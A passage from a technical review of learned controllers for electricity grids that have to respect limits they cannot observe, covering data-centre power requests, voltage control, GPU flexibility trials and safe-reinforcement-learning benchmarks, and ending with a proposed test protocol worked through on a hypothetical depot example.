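The operator chooses the cut by minimising a weighted sum of the cut, the cost of generation and any departure from the power stations' planned output. The weight on the cut is 100,000 per MW, while generation costs 10 to 120 Australian dollars per MWh, so the operator adjusts the power stations' output before it cuts the data centre's power. The solution must keep every line within its rating even if demand at five of the network's 39 nodes differs from the forecast by 7%. The accepted power also cannot rise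 by more than 150 MW from one interval to the next.

The data centre may receive the same 60 MW cut whether a line is full, supply cannot change fast enough, or the operator is allowing for a forecast error that never happens.

### From planned work to a power request

The data centre has three groups of processors. Frontier training, which produces the largest new models, draws up to 550 MW and is expensive to delay. Batch work, such as smaller training runs, draws up to 220 MW and can wait. Inference, which answers users' requests, draws up to 330 MW and cannot be postponed. Idle processors still draw 20% to 30% of their group's maximum.

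The learned policy chooses a target level for each group and a charging or discharging rate for the battery. If it plans to run frontier training at 90%, batch work at 80% and inference at 50%, with the battery idle, the processors need about 897 MW. Cooling and conversion losses raise the request to 1,033 MW.

If the operator cuts this by 60 MW, an optimiser looks for the allocation closest to the plan, with a small penalty for using the battery. The battery can cover the whole cut by discharging at 57 MW, which uses 15 MWh of stored energy per quarter-hour. It starts with 270 MWh and must keep at least 30 MWh, so it could sustain this for four hours. Without the battery, the processors would have to use 52 MW less, which would mean lowering frontier training from 90% to about 76%, or batch work from 80% to about 48%.

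When the battery is not enough, the optimiser's published formula weights a one-percentage-point deviation equally in every group. Lowering frontier training by one point frees 3.85 MW, compared with 1.65 MW for batch work, so an optimiser following the formula literally would cut frontier training first. Only the policy can therefore protect frontier training, by reducing batch work before a cut arrives.

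Lu and Xu trained the policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, on demand and price data from New South Wales from August 2023 to January 2024. The reward falls when training work is behind schedule, when the data centre turns users away and when the operator cuts a request. The policy's inputs include only the most recent cut and accepted amount, so it has very little information about the operator's past behaviour.

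The finished policy can work without knowing the operator's calculation, but it was trained in a simulator that ran the full calculation at every step. An operator that keeps its calculation private would be unlikely to supply such a simulator, and a data centre learning from the real network would receive only 96 replies a day.

### How much did learning help?

Lu and Xu compared SAC with two other learning algorithms (DDPG and TD3), a fixed margin, and a rule of thumb that responds to total demand. All five used the same optimiser to allocate the accepted power.

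| Source of the request | Intervals with a cut | Average cut | Frontier training completed | Batch work completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed buffer | 9.1% | 22.8 MW | 89.4% | 90.8% |
| Rule of thumb | 3.9% | 9.6 MW | 94.6% | 88.3% |
| DDPG | 5.4% | 3.5 MW | 91.3% | 56.5% |
| TD3 | 2.9% | 2.3 MW | 94.0% | 86.2% |
| SAC | 2.8% | 1.0 MW | 98.1% | 88.9% |

The paper's headline result, a drop from 9.1% to 2.8%, compares SAC with the fixed buffer, the weakest strategy by this measure. The rule of thumb reached 3.9% without any learning. SAC's advantage over the rule is clearer in the average cut, which fell by almost 90%, and in the amount of frontier training completed. DDPG did worse than the rule on both kinds of training work, so learning did not guarantee an improvement.

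The fixed buffer's low completion rate may be due mainly to its own power setting rather than to cuts. Its full name, "Fixed-Buffer-85", suggests that it runs at 85% of capacity. The training targets are 94% of capacity, so a data centre running steadily at 85% would complete only about 90% of the targeted training even if the operator accepted every request.

A more informative comparison, with a controller that always requests full power, is missing. Lu and Xu explain that 94% is the most a data centre could deliver with such requests, after allowing for the computing lost to cuts. By that account, always requesting full power would meet both training targets, which SAC did not. The operator would cut such requests more often, but it never cuts more than it has to, so the data centre would lose little computing time by asking for too much. Requesting less benefits the data centre only if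 a cut does harm beyond the work it displaces, for example by disrupting jobs or incurring a contractual charge. In this study, the reward represents that harm by deducting 0.005 points for every megawatt cut.

The period the results cover is also unclear. Lu and Xu describe the test set as the whole of February 2024, but they give the same 98% frontier completion for an "evaluation week" and show the policy's operation from 23 to 29 February. The scores fit a week better. At 0.005 points per megawatt, the fixed buffer's average cut would take about 77 points off its score over a week and 317 over the month, but its reported loss from all causes is only 162 points. Unless the scores are averages over shorter runs, the table covers seven days.

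A week has 672 intervals, so the operator cut SAC's requests in about 19 of them and the rule's in about 26. Fourteen of the cuts to SAC's requests fell on one day, 29 February. With so many cuts on a single day, a difference of about seven intervals in one week is weak evidence that SAC would beat the rule over a year.

Lu and Xu chose a small, easily congested network and lowered its line ratings to 78% of normal so that curtailment would occur about 3% of the time, a rate they consider representative of current proposals. The results show how the strategies rank under those conditions, but they do not predict how often a real operator would curtail a data centre.

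### What the policy learned to do

SAC requested an average of 970 MW when total demand was in its highest quarter and 1,063 MW when it was in its lowest. Lu and Xu call batch work the main flexible resource because its level fell furthest, from 90% to 68%, while frontier training fell from 97% to 81%. But frontier training is the larger group, so its reduction saved more processor power, about 62 MW compared with about 36 MW for batch work.

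On 29 February the policy lowered its request from over 1,100 MW at midnight to 954 MW before the first cut. During the main run of cuts, from 13:15 to 14:45, the operator withheld up to 65 MW. The battery discharged at up to 125 MW, and its stored energy fell from 270 to 144 MWh. When smaller cuts followed at 15:30, the battery was recharging, and the optimiser slowed the charging instead of the processors. By 16:45 the battery was full enough for another event. It was idle for about 93% of the week.

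Lu and Xu also varied the operator's private settings. When the operator allowed for no forecast errors, it made cuts in only 0.4% of intervals, all because of the restriction on how fast the accepted power may change. When it allowed for errors of 7%, it made cuts in 2.8% of intervals. At 13%, it made cuts in 10.0% and withheld about 800 MWh over the week. At the most cautious settings, its calculation had no solution. A data centre that noticed more cuts could not tell whether the network had become more congested or the operator more cautious.

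### Would this approach work for the depot?

A wrong guess by the data centre cannot overload the network, because the operator replies before any power flows and the optimiser has to keep consumption equal to the accepted amount. DDPG therefore lost computing time through its poor requests, but the lines stayed as safe as they did under SAC. At the depot, an equally poor guess could overload the transformer, because the vans start charging without waiting for a reply. The study measures how well a customer anticipates a limit that somebody else enforces, not compliance.

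Lu and Xu also assume that requests are truthful. This assumption is mild with one customer, because an operator that cuts requests as little as possible gives that customer all the available power anyway. If two data centres shared a congested line, each might gain by overstating its needs, as customers with dynamic operating envelopes might. Lu and Xu leave coordination between several data centres to future work.

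Finally, the comparison has no oracle baseline, which would be a data centre that knew the operator's limit in advance. It could request exactly that amount and never be curtailed, even on an equally congested network. The amount of work it completed would be a better benchmark than its curtailment rate, because the gap between that and SAC's 98.1% would show how much work the data centre loses because the operator keeps its calculation private.

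### Controllers that see only nearby voltages

In three studies of smaller customers, different information is private. The controllers know the permitted voltage range but lack some or all of the network model that would show how their actions affect the voltage.

*Safe Bottom-Up Flexibility Provision from Distributed Energy Resources* (Mylonas, Varvarigos and Tsaousoglou, 2025) simulates five buildings on a standard 33-node network. The buildings earn money by reducing consumption or discharging batteries when the electricity market needs power. Since they have no data on the network's layout or line properties, a regression model predicts the voltage at every node from their readings and planned actions. If a predicted voltage is outside the limits, a filter changes the actions to the nearest combination that the model predicts is safe.

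At the depot, such a model might predict that voltage starts at 0.97 of its nominal value and falls by 0.0005 for each kilowatt of charging. With a lower limit of 0.95, the filter would reduce a 50 kW request to 40 kW. The predictions of Mylonas and colleagues were wrong by 0.00138 on average, equivalent to about 3 kW in this example. Their filter has no margin for this error, so it cannot guarantee that an action at the predicted voltage limit is safe.

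In a one-week test, the filtered controllers caused no voltage violations and earned 12% less than the best schedule calculated in hindsight. Two sets of learned controllers without the filter earned 15% and 16% less than that schedule, with one and three violations respectively. Their penalty was only about one cent for a voltage 0.01 below the limit, so it did little to discourage violations.

Missing network data explains only part of the 12% gap, because the schedule in hindsight also used future prices and demand. The buildings also had more information than "local voltage measurements" suggests. Mylonas and colleagues trained the regression model on simulated voltages at all 33 nodes, calculated from a full network model, and the filter needs the readings and planned actions of all five buildings. Mylonas and colleagues leave incomplete measurements to future work.

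Huang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Decentralized Operation of EV Virtual Power Plant with Limited Network Visibility*, gave each controller a narrower view of the network. Four charging stations, with ten chargers each, operate on a 33-node network. Each station's controller receives the voltage and load at its own node and the adjacent ones, and a neural network summarises its recent observations. Training applies a self-adjusting penalty to violations anywhere in the network, although the trained controllers still receive only these local measurements.

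Over 100 simulated days, voltage violations under Huang and colleagues' method averaged 0.0042 of nominal voltage per five-minute step. Three competing algorithms averaged between 0.0061 and 0.0093. Huang and colleagues report a reduction of about 45%, but the reduction was 31% compared with the best competitor. Their method also had the lowest energy cost and left the least charging demand unmet.

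Violations continued, however. The method applies one penalty weight to the combined total of voltage violations and undercharged vehicles, so a controller can offset more of one with less of the other. Separate weights would prevent that, though they would not guarantee compliance. Huang and colleagues did not test a version with data from the whole network, so they could not measure how much of the remaining violation came from limited visibility.

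### Estimating the network from one meter

Liu, Giraldo and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Reinforcement Learning Using Local Smart Meter Data for Voltage Regulation*, come closest to measuring the cost of local information. They control three large batteries on an 18-node low-voltage network. Each battery's controller treats the rest of the network as one voltage source E behind one resistance Z, a simplification known as a Thévenin equivalent. Ignoring the complications of alternating current, two successive readings of voltage V and current I give both values:

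Z = (V₁ − V₂) / (I₂ − I₁),  E = V₁ + Z · I₁

If a meter reads 230 V at 50 A and then 226 V at 70 A, Z is 4/20 = 0.2 ohms and E is 240 V. The controller can then predict that drawing 100 A would lower the voltage to 220 V. This assumes nothing else on the network changed between the readings. If the current rose by only 0.1 A while a neighbour's oven lowered the voltage by 1 V, the formula would give Z = 10 ohms, which is 50 times too high.

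Even with the most extreme values excluded, the raw voltage estimates were wrong by between 0.2% and 2,500%. Liu, Giraldo and colleagues brought most errors within about 4% by fitting correction curves to historical data, and within about 2% by adding a neural network. Even a 2% error is large when the voltage is allowed to vary by only 5% either side of its nominal value.

Training on these estimates took a third as long as training on a full network model, and the final rewards differed by about 30%. That figure is only a rough measure of how much the missing information hurts performance. Each controller earned its reward in its own training environment, so the difference includes errors in scoring as well as worse decisions.

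Each controller had learned to correct the voltage alone, which also caused a problem when several operated together. They all charged at once when the voltage was high and pushed it below the lower limit. Liu, Giraldo and colleagues let neighbouring controllers share their planned actions and voltage estimates, and also tried scaling every action down by the same factor. Coordination worked with three batteries when the factor was above about 0.5, but with six the factor had to be below about 0.4. Some violations remained, partly because the batteries could not deliver enough power.

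The depot and the bus garage down the road could cause the same problem. If both started charging in response to a high voltage, each would be acting sensibly on its own reading, but together they could overload the network. Even with an accurate estimate of the network from past readings, neither controller could tell what the other was about to do.

### Trials with real processors

Field trials have shown that data centres can reduce their power on request. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on 256 graphics processors (GPUs) in Phoenix, Arizona. Two local utilities required the software to reduce power by 25%, hold the reduction for three hours, take 15 minutes to ramp down and up, and stay below the original level afterwards. The software met these requirements on both test days, 1 and 3 May.

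The software reduced power by limiting the power of individual processors, pausing jobs and giving some jobs fewer processors. Each job had a label for how much slowing its user would tolerate, from none to 50%. In one mix of jobs, those that could not be slowed occupied 14 of the 32 groups of processors. If every group normally drew the same power, the other 18 would have had to cut theirs by about 44% to reduce the total by 25%. Colangelo and colleagues report that, across 33 experiments, the software always met the power target without slowing any job more than its label allowed.

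They had measured each job's power use and performance beforehand. Williams, Colangelo and colleagues (2026) did without some of that preparation in a London test, described in *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers*. They ran a 130 kW cluster of 96 GPUs for five days without telling the power controller when jobs would start or finish. Electrical Review's *UK-first AI grid trial cuts London data centre power demand* (2026) dates the trial to December 2025 and reports more than 200 simulated grid events. Williams and colleagues describe these more precisely as 22 dispatch events containing more than 200 power targets, all of which the cluster met.

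Some events came with several minutes' notice and others with none. In an emergency based on a lightning strike in 2019, the cluster cut its power by about 30% within 40 seconds. National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology* puts the time at roughly 30 seconds. Other events called for cuts of 10% to 40% lasting two to ten hours. High-priority jobs ran at nearly full speed because the software slowed or delayed less important ones.

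Each signal stated the power target, the start time, the duration and how fast the power should fall and recover. Even in the events without notice, the controller therefore had the limit as soon as it applied, although it had no warning of the operator's decision. The job schedule was hidden, so the software also had to handle an uncertain load, like that of a depot where the vans' arrival times are unknown. Cutting the depot's power from 100 to 70 kW would be the same 30% reduction, and the London result suggests that a controller could do this quickly if the message arrived and enough of its load could wait.

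Neither trial tested how the controller would handle a lost message, a wrong figure or a limit it had to infer. In February, the energy company CPower (2026) announced a similar test in which a software platform relayed signals from California's grid operator to GPU servers. The three tests make slow computers a less convincing explanation for a breach, but they provide no evidence that a controller can respect a limit it has not received.

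The trials were also small. The data centre modelled by Lu and Xu could draw nearly 10,000 times as much power as the London cluster. In TD World's *UK Trial Demonstrates Data Centers Can Adjust Electricity Demand Using AI Technology* (2026), the president of National Grid Partners nevertheless says the London trial showed that data centres can be connected without major new network capacity. Williams and colleagues are more cautious and note that larger sites would have to coordinate computing, cooling and the building's power supply. Emerald AI, which makes the software, employs most of the people who wrote the Phoenix and London reports.

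Moving work to another site adds load to the power network there, which has its own limit. Williams and colleagues also restricted a 60 kW cluster in Virginia for three hours while a similar cluster in Illinois took over some of its requests. The requests came from a testing program. Power use in Illinois rose by 3.1 kW, and the first response to requests in Virginia took about 30 milliseconds longer. The extra load was harmless at that scale, but a large data centre that moved work to avoid one operator's limit would need to know whether the power network at the other site could carry it.

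Operators have not yet settled how they will send such information. In June, Trabish (2026) reported in *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* that utilities and data centres were still looking for common operating guidelines. In September, Parker (2026) announced in *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance* an industry coalition to promote data centres that adjust their demand to grid conditions. If operators adopt signals like those used in London, customers will not have to guess the current limit, but under a protocol like the one Lu and Xu modelled, a customer would still have to request power before learning how much it could use.

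## Do benchmarks test limits the controller cannot see?

The London trial did not test what a controller does when it does not receive the limit. A simulated benchmark, a fixed set of tasks and scores for comparing algorithms, could test this safely. But most benchmarks for constrained control test whether an algorithm can learn to respect a limit that never changes, and they give the learner a measurement of every violation during training.

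### Robots and factories

OpenAI's Safety Gym established the approach in 2019 by giving the learner a cost signal alongside the reward. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) does the same in eight tasks with simulated robots. In one, a humanoid robot must stay within a speed limit, and in another, a spider-like robot must keep certain legs off the ground. Each task has three levels of difficulty.

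The controller normally receives readings of the robot's posture and movement, distances, and compass direction. It can instead receive small images from a camera on the robot or an external one. The camera on the robot doesn't show what is behind the robot, so the controller observes only part of the state.

For most kinds of violation, such as speeding, the cost of a step does not depend on the size of the violation. A policy counts as safe if its total cost per run averages below 25. Tomilin and colleagues trained seven constrained algorithms, and one that ignores the cost, for 500 million steps each. No constrained algorithm was best across all the tasks, and learning safe behaviour from images remained largely unsolved. Image tasks require both recognising objects and remembering those out of view, so a poor score could come from failing at either.

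*SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) applies the same framework to nine kinds of industrial planning. The controller might blend raw materials, order stock, schedule compressor maintenance or switch power stations on and off. It typically observes current stocks or the equipment's condition, along with demand forecasts. The cost signal penalises violations such as overfilling a store, selling a blend that fails its specification or running a compressor during repairs. The budget for the total cost is again 25.

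Most of these tasks involve no randomness, so optimisation software can calculate the highest reward possible while satisfying every constraint. For a version of the maintenance task with random machine failures, the software calculates an upper bound by assuming that the planner knows every failure in advance, which makes the bound an oracle baseline for future events but not for a hidden limit.

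Ramanujam and colleagues tested eight algorithms on eight problems, counting a problem as reasonably well solved if the reward was within 35% of the optimum and the average cost stayed below 25. At least one algorithm achieved this for stock ordering, generator scheduling, grid batteries and both versions of the maintenance task. None achieved it for blending or the two factory-scheduling tasks. The strongest method overall combined a self-adjusting penalty on violations with a cap on the size of each policy update. It met the cost limit in five of the eight problems, while two other methods met it in only one.

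These algorithms struggled even though the limits were fixed and the learner received the cost. Ramanujam and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to abrupt boundaries between feasible and infeasible schedules, where a small change in an action can greatly change the cost. For example, a slightly larger batch may leave too little material for the next job.

The cost totals are also hard to interpret. In one factory-scheduling task, the cost adds the number of stock limits broken to the amount by which the simulator had to change the requested batches. A total of 20 could come from many broken limits or from a few requests that were far too large and that the simulator corrected. At the depot, this would be like adding transformer overloads to the reductions a shield had already made to requests.

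### A month on the transmission grid

Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) developed the *RL2Grid* benchmark with transmission operators, including RTE in France and 50Hertz in Germany. The controller runs a simulated grid with 14, 36 or 118 substations for a month, in five-minute steps. In 32 tasks it changes how lines and other equipment connect, and in seven it adjusts the output of power stations. It observes generation, demand, how much of each line's capacity is in use, and any planned maintenance. In some tasks a simulated opponent also disconnects lines without warning.

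Another 64 tasks add one of two constraints. One forbids the controller from leaving demand unmet or splitting the grid into separate parts, and either event ends the run. The other caps the total number of line overloads and resulting disconnections over the run. An appendix gives a threshold of 50 for the first constraint and 0 for the second. These figures are probably swapped, because the main text gives the first constraint a threshold of 0, and a run that ends at the first violation could never reach 50.

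The main score is survival, the share of the month before the grid collapses. On the smallest grid, PPO, a standard learning algorithm, kept the grid running for 74% of the month when it could choose from 50 actions. With a rule that made it do nothing unless a line exceeded 95% of its capacity, it kept the grid running for 99% of the month. On the three larger grids in the main comparison, no algorithm averaged more than 29% survival, with or without such rules.

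Marchesini and colleagues tested a constrained algorithm, Lagrangian PPO, only on the smallest grid. It controlled the grid poorly, frequently exceeded the thresholds and caused worse overloads than the algorithms without constraints. They suggest that the constraints make good performance harder to find. The discount factor of 0.9 per five-minute step may also contribute. It gives little weight to overloads more than two hours away, but the constraint covers the whole month.

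The grid controller cannot predict the opponent's unannounced line failures, just as the depot's controller cannot predict an unannounced restriction. However, a lost line appears in the grid controller's next observation, whereas the depot's controller may never observe that the operator has lowered the depot's limit.

OpenG2G (2026) is a platform for testing how data centres and the grid coordinate. Researchers could use such a platform to test exchanges like the one Lu and Xu modelled.

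### When the limit tightens after training

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PowerZooJax*, come closest to testing an unannounced change in a limit. Their benchmark has five tasks, each lasting a simulated day:

- Five generating companies bid into an electricity market.
- A transmission operator schedules 54 generators.
- A local network operator reduces or postpones demand at six sites.
- Twelve batteries, solar inverters and flexible loads cooperate on a local network.
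- A data centre schedules its computing, cooling, battery and diesel generator.

The controllers in the second, third and fifth tasks see their whole system, while the bidders and the twelve devices each see only part of theirs. Pan and colleagues distinguish constraints that allow a budget of expected cost from those that allow no violation at any step. The two overlap in practice, because Pan and colleagues also trained the Lagrangian controllers for the transmission and local-network tasks with a budget of zero, which amounts to allowing no violations.

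The transmission task allows no overloaded lines and no shortfall in reserve generating capacity. After training, Pan and colleagues also tested the controllers with every line's rating reduced to 85% of its original value.

| Controller | Cost per day | Steps short of reserve | Steps with an overload | Steps with an overload, ratings at 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, reward only | £1.58m | 7.3% | 35.5% | 49.3% |
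| Cheapest generators first | £2.89m | 1.0% | 12.4% | 33.7% |
| Lagrangian PPO | £3.50m | 0% | 5.9% | 15.6% |
| All generators on | £4.34m | 0% | 3.5% | 5.0% |

No controller met both requirements, even at the original ratings. The number of overloaded steps is also a poor measure of how severe the overloads were. Lagrangian PPO had about one-sixth as many overloaded steps as ordinary PPO, but only about 1/140 of the total overload per run.

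With the lower ratings, Lagrangian PPO overloaded lines in more than twice as many steps, while its daily cost stayed at £3.50 million, so it evidently did not spend much more to relieve them. The controller sees each line's flow as a share of its capacity, but Pan and colleagues do not specify whether that capacity was the original or the reduced rating. The controller could see that the lines had become fuller only if it was the reduced rating.

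The task with twelve devices is a clearer test. Each device's controller sees the voltage at its own connection and at four nearby points, the lowest, highest and average voltages on the network, the time, and the device's condition. It does not see the permitted voltage range. Pan and colleagues trained the controllers with a range of 0.94 to 1.06 times nominal voltage, then scored them against 0.96 to 1.04.

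The controllers behaved exactly as before, because nothing they could observe had changed. Voltages left the narrower range in 8.7 of the 48 half-hour steps without control and in 6.0 with a simple rule that responds to local voltage. The controllers trained with a fixed penalty did best, at 4.9 steps, while the Lagrangian ones averaged 7.9. Voltages stayed within the original range even without control, so the Lagrangian method had very little to learn from. The fixed-penalty controllers probably did better because the actions that reduced energy losses also raised low voltages.

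This test measures the margin that a controller happens to keep under the old limit. The controllers received no penalty, message or other evidence that the limit had changed, so the test does not measure whether they can detect a new limit and adjust. Their neural networks also had no memory, so a notice could not have influenced later decisions.

### Constraints that hardly matter

A benchmark can also include a constraint but do little to test compliance with it. In the local network task, PPO trained only to reduce energy losses left an average of 0.0003 network points per step outside the permitted voltage range. Lagrangian PPO, which was penalized for violations, left 0.017, about 50 times as many. In Pan and colleagues' results, the controller with the lowest losses also had the fewest violations, although they describe low losses and safe voltages as conflicting goals.

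The reward explains much of this result. It counts only the energy lost in the wires, so the controller can improve its score by cutting customers' demand without a penalty. PPO cut about 17 MWh a day, and lower demand also prevents low voltages. Reporting unserved demand would show how much electricity customers went without for PPO to score well.

The local network task also includes Sauté PPO, in which the controller observes how much of its violation budget remains. The budget was 192 violations, apparently per day, counting each network point outside the range at each step. A network with no control averages only about 10 a day by that count, so the budget would almost never restrict the controller. This may explain why Sauté PPO's losses were within 0.1% of those of ordinary PPO.

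In the data-centre task, even the controller that schedules nothing has almost no violations, so the scores mainly reflect energy use, running costs and emissions. The best algorithm, SAC, scored −2,595, against −2,845 for PPO and −3,111 without scheduling.

In the market task, a company sees neither its rivals' bids nor the calculation that turns all the bids into prices and output. But the companies have no limit to respect, because Pan and colleagues record overloaded lines only as a diagnostic. The learned bidders earned £395,000 a day between them, compared with £6,900 for bidding at cost and £598,000 for always bidding the maximum.

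### Benchmarks that hide the constraint or the state

*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) introduced a benchmark that does hide the constraint. The learner receives the reward and records of an expert who obeys the constraint, but no cost signal. In some tasks, a simulated robot must not cross an invisible boundary. Others use recorded motorway traffic and hide a limit on the car's speed or its distance from other vehicles. The benchmark measures how often the learned policy breaks the true limit and how much reward it collects before doing so.

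The inference methods from 2024 and 2026 described earlier changed what the learner needs, but their tests still measure whether it recovers the limit that the expert obeyed. A depot controller that inferred a 100 kW limit from last year's records would pass such a test, then overload the depot's transformer if the operator had since lowered the limit to 70 kW.

In 2025, Tao and colleagues released POBAX, a suite of tasks with hidden state that includes navigation, games and control from images. They require that memory be able to improve the score. An agent that sees more of the state should do clearly better than one that sees less, with other factors roughly equal. Otherwise, a higher score might come from, for example, better image processing rather than from coping with missing information. The suite is not designed to test constraints.

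The earlier depot example, in which the limit is random and there is no signal, shows why this criterion is needed for hidden limits. A controller that knows the limit can draw far more than one that does not, but memory cannot narrow the gap because past evenings contain no information about tonight's limit. A benchmark with such a task would measure caution rather than the ability to infer a limit.

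The table compares the six benchmarks. A fixed limit counts as visible if the learner receives the cost signal, because the learner can then find the limit during training.

| Benchmark | Is part of the state hidden? | Is the threshold hidden? | Is the violation rule hidden? | Is another party's decision process hidden? | Does the learner receive the cost? | Does the limit change after training? |
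|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAX | With a camera on the robot | No | No | No | Yes | Not in the main comparison |
| SafeOR-Gym | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| RL2Grid | Very little | No | No | Only for line failures | In the constrained tasks | No |
| PowerZooJax | In two of five tasks | Only after the voltage range narrows | No | Only in the market task | Yes | In tests of two tasks |
| Constraint inference (2022) | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
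| POBAX | Yes | No constraint | No constraint | None that sets a limit | No constraint | No constraint |

None of the six benchmarks changes a limit after training and then gives the controller evidence it could use to detect the change. None requires a learner to infer a constraint without a cost signal while part of the state is also hidden. None includes another party that uses a private calculation to set a limit the controller must respect. The depot could face all three conditions at once.

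### A test for hidden limits

This reference proposes the following protocol, which nobody has yet tried. The designer trains the controller in a simulator with the true cost signal. During the test, the controller receives only the signals the real site would provide, such as meter readings, late statements or monthly bills. The simulator changes the limit at a time unknown to the controller, and the test then runs long enough for the controller to detect the change and respond.

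The test compares the learned controller with three others. An oracle baseline receives the current limit, and a memoryless baseline sees only the current observation. Both should use the same learning method as the controller under test, so that a difference in scores reflects a difference in information. The third baseline keeps a fixed safety margin and does not learn. Before changing the limit, the designer checks that the controller under test, which has memory, scores better than the memoryless one. If it doesn't, the signals may carry no useful information, or the controller may have failed to learn from them.

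The results should list separately the reward, the number of violations, their size, and the capacity the controller could have used but didn't. A single score would hide the differences between these, as the transmission results did by including the number of overloaded steps but not the size of the overloads.

Suppose the depot has one busy hour each evening, when the neighbours draw 30 kW and the vans could use up to 70 kW. The limit is normally 100 kW but falls to 70 kW on one evening in ten. Restrictions come in clusters, with a 55% chance of one after a restricted evening and a 5% chance after a normal one. The operator does not announce tonight's limit, but each morning it reports the previous evening's limit. Energy for the vans is worth €0.30 per kWh, and the training penalty for violations is €1 per kWh.

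The memoryless controller cannot use the morning's statement in the evening. Its expected penalty for each kWh above 70 kW is 0.10 × €1 = €0.10, less than the €0.30 it earns, so it always loads the transformer to 100 kW. For the controller with memory, the expected penalty per kWh is €0.55 after a restricted evening, so it keeps the load to 70 kW. After a normal evening the expected penalty is €0.05, and it loads the transformer to 100 kW.

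With these choices, the memoryless controller averages €18.00 an evening after penalties, the controller with memory €18.75 and the oracle €20.10. Memory closes about a third of the gap between the memoryless controller and the oracle, so the task passes the check.

Now suppose the operator lowers the restricted limit from 70 to 60 kW without announcing it, though the morning statements show the new limit. One version of the learned controller uses the statement only to tell whether last night was restricted, and then draws the 70 kW it learned in training. Another version reads the new limit from the statement and draws 60 kW. The fixed-margin controller always draws 70 kW, the lowest limit seen in training. The table gives the expected results over 1,000 evenings after the change.

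| Controller | Energy for the vans per evening | Evenings with an overload | Average overload on those evenings | Unused capacity per evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 66 kWh | 0 | None | 0 kWh |
| No memory | 70 kWh | 100 | 40 kW | 0 kWh |
| Fixed margin | 40 kWh | 100 | 10 kW | 27 kWh |
| Memory, draws the 70 kW learned in training | 67 kWh | 100 | 23.5 kW | 1.35 kWh |
| Memory, draws the stated figure | 66 kWh | 45 | 40 kW | 1.8 kWh |

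The memoryless controller would rank first on energy alone. The controller that reads the stated figure delivers exactly as much energy as the oracle, but it overloads the transformer on 45 evenings, the first evening of each run of restrictions. The extra energy it takes on those evenings equals the capacity it leaves unused when a restriction has just ended, so both errors are visible only in the separate figures.

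The number of overloads is also misleading on its own. Three of the controllers each overload the transformer on 100 evenings, but their average excess ranges from 10 to 40 kW. The fixed margin has the smallest overloads and wastes the most capacity. Lowering its load to 60 kW would prevent every overload and leave the vans with 30 kWh an evening. The designer should therefore test several margins before concluding that a learned controller is better.

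The protocol should also include changes that relax the limit. If the operator raises the restricted limit from 70 to 85 kW, both versions with memory commit the same violations, overloading the transformer by 15 kW on 45 evenings. But the version that still draws 70 kW leaves an average of about 2.2 kWh unused per evening, compared with 0.7 kWh for the version that reads the new limit.

Such tests should run fast enough to repeat for many limits and many kinds of signal. Pan and colleagues trained the controllers for the twelve devices for ten million steps in 79 seconds by running the whole simulation on a graphics processor, compared with more than 16 hours on an ordinary processor. Their voltage test already changes the limit without giving the controllers the new range. To fit this protocol, it would need controllers with memory, a signal that arrives after a violation, and a version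 in which the controllers receive the new range.
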